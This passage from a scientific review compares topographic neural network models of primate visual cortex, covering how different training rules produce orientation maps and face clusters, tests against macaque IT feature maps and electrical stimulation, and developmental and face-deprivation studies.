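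Tuning depended more on the dataset than on the rule. Truong and Hasson showed the small networks a wedge at 36 angles around the centre and counted the peaks in each unit's response, where two peaks per turn indicate a preferred orientation. On digits, both rules lowered the share of units with two peaks and raised the share with four, while on photographs both did the opposite. These units also receive filter outputs averaged over the whole image, so the sheet is poorly suited to testing for a map like the one in V1. Truong and Hasson attribute the tuning to the simple networks and images and do not treat it as a counterpart of cortical organization.

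Truong and Hasson made a stronger claim in their earlier paper, *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* (2025). They reported that the weight rule gave smooth maps of preferred angle and distance from the centre, while the activity rule did not, and concluded that networks with the weight rule are viable models of visual cortex. The 2026 results support the weight rule on localization but do not show that it gives more cortex-like tuning.

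### Averaging over neighbouring filters

Some researchers change the network's architecture and leave the training objective alone. *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization* (Qian, Dehghani and colleagues, 2024) starts from a ResNet-18 and arranges each layer's filters on a sheet. After every convolution, the network replaces each filter's output with a weighted average over nearby filters, as a stand-in for lateral connections. One version uses equal weights, another uses weights that fall off with distance, and a third uses a "Mexican hat", in which close neighbours add to a filter's output and those slightly further away subtract from it.

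At the edge of a sheet, the average includes activity from the layer below, so the sheets of successive layers join up. The averaging range shrinks during training, much as the neighbourhood does in a self-organizing map. The network is trained only to classify ImageNet photographs.

The early layers developed smooth maps of orientation, spatial frequency and colour, but two of the V1 comparisons are weak. About 60% of the units within reach of a lateral connection differed by less than 45 degrees in preferred orientation, which Qian and colleagues say agrees with measurements in animals. Random, evenly spread preferences would give 50%. The orientation and spatial-frequency maps also tended to cross at right angles, as Nauhaus and colleagues had reported for macaques, but Zhang, Tang and Yu found almost no such tendency in their cell-by-cell data.

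The deeper layers had patches for faces, bodies, scenes, characters and objects. These patches extended across successive layers, which Qian and colleagues compare with how patches stretch from back to front in the ventral stream. A wider averaging range gave larger patches, and shrinking the range faster made them less elongated.

In LLCNN-G, the laterally connected version whose weights fall off with distance, accuracy fell from 69.57% to 53%, the 16.57-point drop that Zhou and colleagues quote. Qian and colleagues emphasise that 53% is still well above the TDANN's accuracy, but the TDANN learned without labels. Topography lowered the TDANN's accuracy by only 4.6 points, less than a third of the drop in LLCNN-G.

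Qian and colleagues argue that their result casts doubt on the need for rules or objectives that create topography, but averaging itself makes neighbouring units respond alike, even before training. If the filters' outputs are independent and each unit takes the mean of three adjacent filters in a row, adjacent units correlate at 0.67, units two steps apart at 0.33 and more distant units not at all. Testing an untrained network with the same averaging would show how much of the final order the averaging accounts for.

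According to *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, researchers have known for decades that short-range lateral excitation produces smooth maps, and Christoph von der Malsburg and Kohonen both used it to imitate early visual areas. The article notes that these maps are smooth because the inputs vary smoothly, and that breaks can appear where examples are unevenly distributed, as they are for objects. This would help explain why a single mechanism can produce gradual change in V1 and distinct patches in later visual areas.

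### Choosing the winner by its usefulness

Self-organizing maps usually come after training because they interfere with learning when researchers apply them during it. Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, traced the problem to how the algorithm selects the winner. They added a self-organizing step to every layer of a ResNet-18 and compared two ways of choosing the winning filter. In the activity-based version, the winner is the filter with the strongest average response to the current batch of images. In the credit-based version, it is the filter whose weights have the largest effect on the classification error $\mathcal L$:

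$$c=\arg\max_i\Bigl\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}\Bigr\rVert^2,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{d_{ci}^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)(w_c-w_i).$$

Here $w_i$ holds the weights of filter $i$, and $d_{ci}$ is its distance from the winner on the sheet. Each training step first adjusts all the weights to reduce the classification error, then pulls the other filters' weights towards the winner's. In the first layer, with 64 filters on an 8-by-8 sheet, $\sigma$ starts at 8. If the winner is in one corner, the pull initially closes some fraction of the gap between its weights and those of an adjacent filter, and 47% of that fraction for the filter in the opposite corner. As $\sigma$ shrinks, only the weights of close neighbours move noticeably.

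This rule in effect makes weights similar without a spatial loss. It also differs from Kohonen's algorithm, which moves units towards the input rather than towards the winner.

The choice of winner changed what the filters learned. When winners were chosen by activity, the same few filters kept winning, and the first layer filled with detectors for colour blobs. When they were chosen by credit, the layer had mostly edge detectors at a range of orientations. Both versions had smooth orientation maps. The activity-based map was smoother, but only the credit-based one had pinwheel-like points. The pinwheel difference is a visual impression, because an 8-by-8 sheet is too small for a reliable count. In the deeper layers, the credit-based network had stronger and more varied clusters for faces, bodies and places.

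Credit-based selection lowered accuracy by 11 points relative to an ordinary ResNet-18, and activity-based selection lowered it by 27. Dehghani and colleagues also report a 26-point drop for the TDANN, again counting the effect of learning without labels as an effect of topography. To find out why the two selection methods differed, they measured whether the self-organizing step worked with or against the classification training. It worked against the training in both versions, but less so with credit-based selection.

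The credit-based clusters also predicted fMRI responses well. Dehghani and colleagues correlated a cluster's average activity with the average response of the matching face, place or body region in three people. The cluster average did better than a weighted sum of all the units in an ordinary ResNet-18. However, they used the best-matching cluster in each network, which favours any model with several clusters to choose from.

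### Neighbours that share variance

The remaining approach comes from statistics. A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a set of hidden variables and learns to reconstruct the input from them, without labels. Normally the hidden variables are independent. Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, placed them on a sheet and made neighbours share a variance:

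$$t=\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{Wu}} .$$

In this formula $z$ and $u$ are two sets of variables that the network computes from the input, $\mu$ is a learned offset and $t$ holds the units' activities. The matrix $W$ sums $u$ over a small area around each unit. Units close together have almost the same divisor, so they tend to be strongly active on the same images, but one can be positive while the other is negative. If two neighbours' signs are independent, their responses can be uncorrelated even though their magnitudes rise and fall together. This constraint on neighbours is weaker than the TDANN's.

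Keller and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single layer of 4,096 units on features from a pretrained AlexNet. The layer developed clusters for faces, bodies and places. The face and body clusters were adjacent in all four runs, and the face cluster was similar in size to the one in their own version of the 2020 TDANN. In both models, the correlation between units' responses also fell with distance. Only the TDANN's loss sets that relation as a target, so the autoencoder's result partly answers the objection that models build it in.

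Adding topography reduced performance slightly in both models. The autoencoder needed about 3.6 bits to encode each input value, compared with 3.4 for a version without topography, while the TDANN's accuracy fell from 45.5% to 40.5%. Because these measures are different, they cannot show which model lost more.

Much of the selectivity of the autoencoder's units may come from AlexNet, as the researchers acknowledge. But an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same features had far fewer category-selective units, so sharing variance increased their number as well as rearranging them. The model has only one layer on top of AlexNet, so it cannot be used to test whether shared variance also produces a V1-like orientation map.

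### Why several rules give similar maps

All these networks combine two pressures. One makes neighbouring units alike, whether through a loss, an average, a pull on weights or a shared variance. The other keeps the sheet from becoming uniform, because a network cannot classify or reconstruct images if all its units do the same thing. The ITN likewise needed both cooperation between nearby units and competition across the sheet. A face cluster is therefore good evidence that these two pressures are enough to produce one, but weak evidence for any particular way of making neighbours alike.

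The word "sufficient" in Qian and colleagues' title is therefore fair, but it does not make lateral connections the most likely explanation for cortical maps. Networks can develop maps with lateral connections and no spatial loss, as theirs does, or with a spatial loss and no lateral connections.

Category clusters are the least useful result for choosing between models, because nearly every rule produces them. Finer properties of the maps separate the rules better. The two neighbour losses differed in localization and dimensionality, and only one of the two ways of choosing a winner produced pinwheel-like points. Topo-Omni has category clusters but no clear pinwheels, which AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect is because the model lacks anatomical markers.

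Experiments on lateral connections could also distinguish the rules. Qian and colleagues' network averages over neighbours whenever it processes an image, so removing the averaging after training should immediately make neighbouring responses less alike. The credit-based network uses its self-organizing step only during training, then runs as an ordinary ResNet-18 with the whole map stored in its weights. Silencing lateral connections in an adult animal should therefore blur or break up the map if cortex works like the first network, but leave it in place if cortex works like the second.

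## Tests on macaque inferotemporal cortex: feature maps and electrical stimulation

Nearly every topographic network develops face clusters, so two groups have set harder tests. One compared the layout of many visual features in monkeys, people and networks. The other used networks to choose where to electrically stimulate a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, then checked whether the animal's decisions changed as predicted.

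### Mapping 25 features at once

Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, scanned three macaques and four people with fMRI. To avoid basing their map on a few categories chosen in advance, they took its features from a neural network. They passed 200,000 ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and reduced the responses of its fc7 layer to 25 independent components. The method finds the 25 directions in which the responses vary most, then rotates them until the values along each one are as far from a bell curve as possible. The components keep 78% of the variance.

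For each component, the researchers picked the 50 photographs nearest its positive end and the 50 nearest its negative end. Some ends have photographs of one category, such as dogs or buildings, while others have round objects or stripes of any kind. In the scanner, 24-second blocks of photographs from the two ends alternated. At each place on the cortex, the researchers divided the difference between the two responses by the response to a fixed control set, which gave one number per component. These 25 numbers are that place's preferred feature, and the researchers averaged them over squares of 2 by 2 millimetres. Going by the number and length of the scans, this took about 37 hours of usable scanning per monkey and 22 per person.

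Each monkey's map had at least ten dimensions that were reliable across halves of the data, which challenges the two-axis scheme of Bao, Tsao and colleagues. Its axes, animacy and stubbiness, were among the seven familiar features that best explained the maps, but all seven together reached only 56% of the noise ceiling. Adding two axes extracted from the brain data raised this to 82.5%.

Along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the temporal lobe, stripes that prefer animals alternate with stripes that Bao's scheme doesn't explain. Yao and colleagues also used the map to predict that the unexplained stripes would prefer objects with fine textures. A second fMRI experiment supported this prediction, as did electrode recordings from 86 neurons in one of the texture-preferring regions. In a comparison region, 56 neurons preferred the opposite set of pictures.

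### A coarse gradient and a fine one

The strongest pattern in the monkey maps is a coarse gradient across the groove, roughly from the top of the temporal lobe to the bottom. The second strongest runs along the groove, from back to front, and repeats at much shorter intervals. The researchers measured these patterns by sliding each map over itself and computing the correlation at every offset. A map of stripes 15 millimetres apart, for example, matches itself after a 15-millimetre shift across the stripes or any shift along them. The coarse gradient was strongest at one or two cycles per 66 millimetres, which means it repeats every 33 to 66 millimetres. The fine one was strongest at four or five cycles, so it repeats every 13 to 17 millimetres. Both differences in strength held across the six hemispheres (p about 0.001 for each).

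On this view, the row of face patches along the temporal lobe is a series of peaks in one fine gradient. Yao and colleagues offer this view as a description and do not claim it is more fundamental than a list of separate regions.

### 63 networks that missed the pattern

To find out whether smoothness produces such a pattern by itself, Yao and colleagues trained 63 topographic networks modelled on the 2020 TDANN. Each was an AlexNet that learned ImageNet's labelled categories. Its sheet held the units of fc6, fc7 or both, and had the outline of the monkey's IT map, since the shape of a cortical area can affect the patterns that form in it. The objective was

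$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+w\,\underset{i\neq j}{\operatorname{mean}}\bigl(C_{ij}-f(d_{ij})\bigr)^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the responses of two units, $d_{ij}$ is their distance in millimetres, and $w$ is the spatial weight (10, 20 or 40). The function $f$ sets the target correlation, and the researchers tried seven versions of it. Three had the form $1/(1+d/s)$, with $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres. The other four had the form

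$$f(d)=\Bigl(1-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\Bigr)e^{-d^2/2s^2},$$

with $s$ from 2 to 8 millimetres. This is a "Mexican hat", the shape that Qian and colleagues used in one version of their lateral connections. With $s=4$ the target is 0.30 at 4 millimetres and −0.14 at 8.

The networks succeeded by the usual standards. Response correlation fell with distance as the target specified, and face-selective units formed clusters even at a strict threshold (d′ of 0.85). The researchers then showed the networks the same 2,500 pictures as the monkeys, averaged the units over the same 2-millimetre squares and analysed the maps in the same way.

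Three numbers summarised the pattern: the range of spatial scales in the map, how strongly its gradients favour one direction, and how close the favoured directions at two scales are to a right angle. The third, the orthogonality index, treats the preference at each scale as an arrow and takes the largest cross product between any two. Arrows of length 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.30 at right angles, 0.15 at 30 degrees and 0 if they are parallel. The monkeys scored higher on all three numbers than every network with a similar overall scale. The networks' gradients repeated at only one scale, in a grid-like arrangement with no clear direction.

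In this test, object training and a smoothness rule were not enough to lay out macaque IT for this family of models. The features are unlikely to be the cause. AlexNet supplied the 25 components, so the test pictures suited the networks. Yao and colleagues also rearranged the squares of the monkeys' own map until similarity fell with distance as one of the target functions requires. The rearranged map kept the monkeys' features but still lacked the pair of gradients. Self-organizing maps with 6,400 units, given the 25 components, also lacked the pair.

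The spatial loss itself probably works against the monkey pattern. Suppose that a map contains just two features of equal importance. One varies only across the groove and repeats every 50 millimetres, and the other varies only along it and repeats every 15. Now compare places 7.5 millimetres apart:

| Direction of the 7.5 mm step | Similarity in the coarse feature | Similarity in the fine feature | Average |
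|---|---|---|---|
| Along the groove | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Across the groove | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A target that depends only on distance has one value at 7.5 millimetres, so it cannot match both 0 and 0.79. The loss therefore penalises any map whose similarity falls faster in one direction than in another. Averaging over many features could cancel these directional differences, but in the monkeys the average over all 25 components still had two clear orientations.

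The relative loss of the 2024 TDANN also depends on distance alone, so it may well fail in the same way. Yao and colleagues did not test it, and they did not test networks with a wiring cost or without weight sharing. They accept that some other constraint might produce the pattern. One candidate is a series of areas laid end to end, each with its own map, so that the maps would repeat along the series and vary slowly across it. The laterally connected network of Qian and colleagues, which joins the sheets of successive layers, has a partly similar structure. Another candidate is retinotopic input, because it gives the sheet a preferred direction. This input fixed the positions of faces and scenes in the 2025 network of Blauch and colleagues.

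### Human maps that look like the models

The same analysis gave a different result for human maps, which were largely indistinguishable from a matching set of networks. Yao and colleagues trained these networks on a sheet with the outline of the human map, using target functions twice as wide. The human maps also differed from the monkey maps on all four of the study's measures, the three above and the overall scale (p from 0.0001 to 0.012). That comparison treated the six monkey and eight human hemispheres as separate cases, although two hemispheres of one brain are not independent.

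This is the closest the models come to success here, but they match the human data only in lacking a pattern, and noise can also remove a pattern. The human data came from 40% fewer scans per component and from voxels 3 mm wide, compared with about 1.5 mm in the monkeys, which also received a contrast agent that strengthens the signal. Yao and colleagues prefer a biological explanation, in which tools, letters and other artificial things have distorted an older, more regular layout. Repeating the monkey analysis with fewer scans and added noise would help to choose between the two explanations.

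The species also differed in what their maps represent. In people, the parts of the temporal lobe with the weakest preference for animals preferred inanimate objects. In monkeys, the corresponding parts showed little preference between animals and objects and responded to fine detail. A separate experiment with three monkeys and eight people confirmed the difference, so a network that matches one species' preferences in these areas will not match the other's.

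### Simulating drugs, light and current

Even if a model's map matches the cortical map, the match may reveal little about what the tissue does. Experimenters test function by disturbing a small piece of cortex and observing behaviour. A network with a cortical sheet can imitate these experiments because its units have positions, so a simulated drug or current can be applied to a small area.

Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, turned four published studies of primate IT into five such tests. The experimenters had silenced tissue with muscimol or light while animals judged whether a face was male or female, silenced it with muscimol during object recognition, and stimulated it electrically while animals detected or identified faces. For each technique, the team wrote a "perturbation module", a formula that converts a dose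 or current into a change in activity that fades with distance. They set each module's parameters from neural recordings and fitted nothing to behaviour.

A network trained with object labels and a spatial loss reproduced the main finding in all five tests, while a random layout of units reproduced only one. The spatially trained network could have failed, because nothing in its training involved drugs or currents. But the benchmarks mainly separate clustered layouts from unclustered ones, so any of the networks with face clusters might pass, whichever rule produced the clusters. Suppose that a tenth of all units are face-selective and that a current reaches 100 units. In a random layout, the current excites about ten face units wherever the electrode is, give or take three. In a clustered layout, it can excite nearly 100 in one place and none in another, so behaviour depends on the site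 only when the layout is clustered.

The scoring is also lenient. The model passes a test if it reproduces the central qualitative claim of a study, regardless of the size of the effect. The five successes concern pictures on the side of the visual field opposite the treated hemisphere.

Margalit and colleagues also simulated stimulation in their 2024 paper. They imitated implanted devices that differ in spatial precision and how much cortex they cover, as a proof of principle for designing visual prostheses. There were no animal data to check these simulations against, so they illustrate a use for the TDANN rather than test it.

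### Choosing electrodes for two monkeys

The more serious test is to predict first and stimulate afterwards. Mehrer and colleagues did this with two male macaques that had Utah arrays, grids of 64 electrodes, in the posterior part of IT. Their candidate models were 43 networks trained by the 2024 TDANN's recipe on various sets of photographs. The procedure had six steps:

1. Show the monkey 4,000 artificial pictures and record the responses, two to four days before the stimulation session. The pictures came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image.
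2. Predict each array's responses from the deepest layer of each network with a weighted sum, and keep the best pairs of array and network.
3. Slide and rotate a simulated array over the network's sheet, and keep the placement where its 64 sites correlate best, on average, with the real ones. Each electrode now has a partner on the sheet.
4. For each candidate electrode, generate sequences of seven pictures that should raise its activity step by step.
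5. Simulate a current at the partner site and calculate how far it would shift the network's choices between the two ends of the sequence.
6. Stimulate the monkey at the electrodes, and with the sequences, for which the network predicts the largest shift.

Step 2 matters because the networks varied a good deal. For the first monkey, the share of variance explained ran from below zero to 0.27, and for the second from 0.05 to 0.19. The current in step 5 follows the formula of Schrimpf and colleagues,

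$$\Delta r(d)=\min\bigl(r_{\text{base}}+\gamma f_{\text{pulse}},\ r_{\max}\bigr)\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the electrode, $f_{\text{pulse}}$ the pulse rate and $\gamma$ a gain. The baseline rate $r_{\text{base}}$ is 30 spikes per second and the ceiling $r_{\max}$ is 200. The reach $\lambda$ grows with the current $I$, and at a distance of one $\lambda$ the effect has dropped to 37%.

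In each trial, the monkey saw one picture from a sequence for 200 milliseconds. The two end pictures then appeared, and the monkey looked at the one that seemed more like the picture it had just seen. In a random half of trials, one electrode delivered 50 microamperes for 200 milliseconds around the time of the first picture. The measure of success was the change in the area under the curve that plots the share of choices for one end picture against position in the sequence. The network chose by comparing activity patterns in its deepest layer. It has no trial-to-trial noise, so the researchers averaged over 30 sequences per site to get a smooth curve.

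### What the stimulation did

| | Experiment 1, monkey 1 | Experiment 1, monkey 2 | Experiment 2, monkey 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured shifts | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 95% interval | 0.20–0.89 | 0.16–0.85 | – |
| p for the correlation | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.8 |
| Average shift towards the target | not significant | not significant | significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, the network ranked the combinations of site and sequence fairly well, but the monkeys' choices did not move reliably in the intended direction. The network also overestimated the size of the shifts. In the second experiment, the choices did move, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the network no longer ranked the combinations reliably. The final paper gives only p > 0.05 for that correlation, and the value of 0.09 comes from the first version by Mehrer and colleagues.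 The test for the shift was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given p ≈ 0.09.

The two results the study needs therefore never occurred together. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the electrodes. Monkey 1 had 13 usable sites in February 2025 and nine in June, and 72% of its 1,024 channels became less reliable between the two dates. Monkey 2's signal was too poor for a second experiment. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a mapping from network to brain fitted in February predicted the June recordings as well as one fitted in June (0.186 against 0.182 of the variance).

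Chance is a simpler explanation for the missing correlation. If the true correlation were 0.55 and the second experiment had nine data points, it would give a correlation of 0.09 or lower about one time in ten. The first experiment was also small. If its p-values are ordinary two-sided values, they correspond to about 15 points for monkey 1 and 19 for monkey 2. Monkey 1 had only 13 sites, so some were probably counted more than once, which would make the evidence a little weaker than the p-values suggest.

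The first experiment tested the model, since a correlation near zero in both animals would have counted against its site-by-site predictions. The shift in the second experiment is less informative about the network. The pictures in each sequence were made from the monkey's own recordings, with a method that Paolo Papale and colleagues had introduced, and already lay along the direction that the electrode's neurons prefer. Stimulating those neurons might therefore push the animal's choices that way however the site was chosen.

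### Pictures of simulated stimulation

Mehrer and colleagues also tried to visualise what a current might make an animal see. They fitted a linear map from the TDANN's deepest layer to the 512 numbers that control the GAN, then simulated a current in a face-selective part of the sheet and regenerated the picture. In one example a cat's tail turned into a second face, and in another a bear's face grew. The researchers compare this with an epilepsy patient who saw illusory faces on top of objects when doctors stimulated a face-selective region.

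The resemblance is suggestive, but raising the activity of face units and decoding the result into a picture should add something face-like anyway. The strongest simulated current was 1,000 microamperes, twenty times what the monkeys received. The control shuffled the same changes in activity across units. This removes both the choice of face units and their closeness on the sheet, so the control cannot show that the closeness matters.

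### The missing comparison without topography

Mehrer and colleagues trained a network without the spatial loss, but used it only to predict IT responses in monkey 1. It did about as well as the topographic networks, explaining 0.27 of the variance in February and 0.19 in June. Margalit and colleagues likewise found that their spatial loss left predictions of IT responses unchanged. Mehrer and colleagues never used the network without topography to choose electrodes. They also had no baseline of randomly chosen sites and sequences, and they have since removed the arrays from both animals.

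The evidence that topography helps to predict the effects of stimulation therefore still rests on the five qualitative tests of Schrimpf and colleagues. Researchers could make part of the missing comparison without new surgery, using the existing stimulation trials. They could run the same pairs of site and sequence through a network trained without the spatial loss, and through a TDANN with its units shuffled on the sheet, and check whether the correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 fall.

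## Development and species differences

Adult cortex and a fully trained network can have similar maps that formed in different ways. Studies of young animals show which maps exist before an animal first sees, which ones need particular experience, and roughly when each appears. Researchers can test topographic networks against these findings by examining the networks' maps at any point in training.

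### Orientation maps before vision

Wiesel and Hubel (1974), in *Ordered arrangement of orientation columns in monkeys lacking visual experience*, closed the eyes of two macaques, one after a day of sight. They stitched the other's eyelids shut immediately after its Caesarean birth. When they recorded from V1 at three and four weeks, preferred orientation changed in regular steps along the electrode's path, and the size and spacing of the steps were close to adult values. Most cells seemed normal, though few responded to both eyes.

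Electrode tracks can show ordered columns but not pinwheels. The best evidence on pinwheels comes from Schottdorf and colleagues, who found that ferrets reared in the dark had a pinwheel density close to that of ferrets reared normally.

Cats open their eyes about a week after birth. *The Role of Visual Experience in the Development of Columns* (1998) reports that orientation maps were present by two weeks of age and developed identically until nearly three weeks, whether the eyes were open or shut. After that, responses deteriorated in cats whose eyes were kept shut. The map can therefore form without vision, which is needed later to maintain it.

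Something other than vision must then organise the connections. Miller (1999) argues that any explanation based on neural activity has to rely on spontaneous activity, which was impossible to measure in such young cats at the time. The usual candidate is waves of activity that pass over each retina, but the cortex may contribute too. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* reports that imaging of ferrets before eye opening found spontaneous activity that rose and fell together in widely separated patches, which later preferred similar orientations. Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf invoke long-range links between columns to stabilise pinwheels, whereas the 2024 TDANN has no connections within a layer.

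Visual experience can still change the map. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* describes kittens that wore goggles passing only near-vertical patterns from about three weeks of age. Two weeks later, 69% of the imaged V1 surface in one example preferred orientations within 22.5 degrees of vertical, a range that covers a quarter of all orientations. It is unclear whether the goggles changed a finished map or shaped one that was still forming. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* reports no detectable V1 maps in kittens younger than 22 days, and suggests that different cameras and gratings may explain the disagreement with the 1998 study.

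### Orientation maps during training

The All-TNN's orientation map appears early in training and then changes little. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu and colleagues liken this to early cortical structure serving as a scaffold for later learning.

The All-TNN's development only loosely resembles an animal's, because a single pass through its training set is 1.5 million photographs, while Wiesel and Hubel's monkeys had ordered columns with almost no visual experience. Photographs both form and refine the model's map, whereas in animals spontaneous activity forms the map and vision refines it. Lu and colleagues ask whether something like retinal waves could form the initial map. Pretraining an All-TNN on simulated waves would test this. Restricting its photographs to vertical edges after the map has settled would show whether the map can be reorganized,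 as a kitten's can.

Before the final training of the 2024 TDANN, Margalit and colleagues sort its units by their responses to gratings. They start from retinotopic positions, reasoning that cortex is retinotopic at birth. But the sorting moves units without changing their connections, whereas activity in a young brain changes the connections of neurons that stay roughly in place. The stage therefore gives the network initial organization comparable to a newborn's, but does not model how that organization develops.

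The TDANNs trained on noise or simple artificial patterns are a better parallel, because they developed V1-like maps but no VTC-like ones. Similarly, orientation columns in cortex form without natural images, but face patches do not, as the deprivation study below shows.

The order of the two stages matters in animals. Griswold and Van Hooser (2025), in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, opened ferrets' eyes early, while spontaneous activity should still have been shaping the circuits, and V1 responses developed abnormally. A comparable experiment would train the TDANN on photographs before its units had been sorted.

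Margalit and colleagues also report a preliminary finding that early layers become organized before late ones, which they believe is roughly how cortex develops. However, *Development of visual cortical function in infant macaques* describes a continuing dispute among neuroscientists over whether cortical areas mature in sequence or all together.

### A map of the visual field in newborn macaques

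In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old. They could not use ordinary mapping because newborns cannot hold their gaze still and pictures evoked almost no fMRI signal beyond the edge of V1. Instead, they recorded spontaneous fluctuations in the signal for about 50 minutes while the monkeys slept or sat in the dark.

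The analysis relies on connected regions tending to fluctuate together. Arcaro and Livingstone divided V1 into eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees, and correlated each band's signal with every voxel elsewhere. They took a voxel in IT to represent central vision if it correlated most strongly with the central band. They had also mapped the visual field conventionally in the same two monkeys after 18 months of age, so they could compare the two maps voxel by voxel.

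The newborn and later maps differed by 2.2 degrees on average outside V1, and by 1.9 degrees in IT. Applying the correlation method to the same monkeys at three years gave a difference of 1.4 degrees, so the method accounts for part of the error. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 degrees would differ by 3.3 degrees on average, and by less if both were weighted towards the centre. The average difference is therefore only modest evidence of a match. The arrangement is stronger evidence, because in newborns a strip representing central vision already ran along the lower lip of the superior temporal sulcus, as it does in adults.

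Part of that strip later became the middle face patch ML, though no face patches appeared until about 200 days of age. In the newborns, activity in the future ML correlated most strongly with activity in the central band of V1, and the correlation fell steadily towards the periphery. The future AL followed this pattern less closely, as its activity correlated with both the most central and the most peripheral bands.

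The monkeys had already had ten days of sight, but Arcaro and Livingstone argue that axons grow too slowly, at 0.4 to 1.4 millimetres a day, to have wired up the whole system after birth. They also note that adult regions for central vision prefer finer detail and more curved contours. A newborn's map of the visual field may therefore come with a rough map of shape, which would favour faces in some places and buildings in others. Their evidence for this in infants is thin. They tested one monkey for fine detail at 110 days and another for curvature at 186 days, which is about when face patches emerge.

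*Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) followed infant macaques from one month to two years of age. Face patches emerged over the first year and then stayed in place. They became more selective because their responses to things other than faces fell. Checkpoints saved during training would show whether a topographic network's face units become more selective in the same way. In the All-TNN, category clusters and the orientation map both stabilise early in training, with no sign of the delay of several months that separates them in the macaque.

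### Macaques raised without seeing faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, wore welders' masks while they raised three macaques by hand. These monkeys had toys, furry surrogates and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Four control monkeys grew up in social housing. The face-deprived monkeys saw faces only in tests, which took at most two hours a week and included no faces before the monkeys were 90 days old.

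Scans showed four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus in the control monkeys, but weak, shifting or no face-selective responses in the deprived monkeys. To measure stability, the researchers correlated each monkey's "faces minus objects" map between sessions. Such a map can be stable just because the voxels that prefer objects are stable, so they repeated the calculation without those voxels.

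| | Control monkeys | Face-deprived monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Face map, correlation between sessions | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| The same without object-selective voxels | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Hand map without object-selective voxels | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Hand-selective voxels in the sulcus, on average | 202 | 311 |

The deficit was specific to faces. Hand, body and scene patches were in roughly their usual places, and the map of the visual field was normal even in the strip where face patches should have been. This is evidence against general damage from abnormal rearing. But hand-rearing and social housing differ in more than exposure to faces, so a group raised by the same staff without masks would have been a better control. Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge that three animals are too few for robust group comparisons, and rely mainly on tests within each monkey.

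A weakness of deprivation experiments is that an inborn patch might have withered from disuse. This can happen in cats, whose orientation maps form without vision but decay if the deprivation continues. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found category-selective regions at birth or a genetic marker for them. Some regions respond more to faces than to scenes at one month, but they respond just as strongly to objects. Arcaro and colleagues add that an inborn face region that vanishes without faces is almost impossible to distinguish from a learned one. This is a fair complaint about the theory of inborn patches but does not refute it. A stronger argument is that normally reared monkeys see faces from birth but show no face patches on fMRI for months, so any inborn patch must be invisible to fMRI even without deprivation.

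In 19 test pictures, all four control monkeys looked more at faces than at hands, and did so before face patches appeared. All three face-deprived monkeys looked more at hands. Arcaro and colleagues infer that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces bring rewards.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training set. Face-selective units still emerged, although they were less selective, and the network could categorise and distinguish faces without significant loss. Features learned from other objects were therefore enough to single out faces in the network, but not in the face-deprived monkeys. AlexNet has no simulated cortical sheet, so the study tested what units prefer, not whether they cluster. Adding a spatial loss would probably gather the face units into a patch,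 which face-deprived macaques lack.

### Why face patches sit in the same place

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* points out that experience can explain why a face patch exists, but not why it lies in the same place in every macaque. Monkeys trained intensively on artificial symbols also develop patches for them in consistent places, which evolution cannot have reserved for symbols. Arcaro and colleagues propose that the consistency comes from the inherited map of the visual field. In their account, an infant learns to look at faces, so faces mostly fall on the centre of gaze and drive the part of IT that represents it. Active synapses grow stronger, and local connections and competition group neurons with similar responses into a patch. Scenes fill the whole view, so scene patches form in the same way in the parts of IT that represent the periphery.

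The adult layout roughly fits an account based on eccentricity. ML and AL lie in the strip for central vision, and scene patches lie in peripheral regions. But the fundal face patches, MF and AF, sit deeper in the sulcus, where the map favours intermediate eccentricities. Hands are harder to explain. The face-deprived monkeys looked at hands more than at faces, yet their hand responses peaked deep in the sulcus, as in control monkeys, and did not take over the vacant face territory. Gaze during 19 pictures is weak evidence of what falls on the centre of gaze all day, so this result does not rule out the account. Still, eccentricity alone probably does not fix the layout, because people look straight at words and tools as well as faces, and these have different regions.

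Another difficulty is that gaze cannot have determined the position of category-related activity in people blind from birth. The inherited layout, or the long-range connections that come with it, would have to determine that position without vision.

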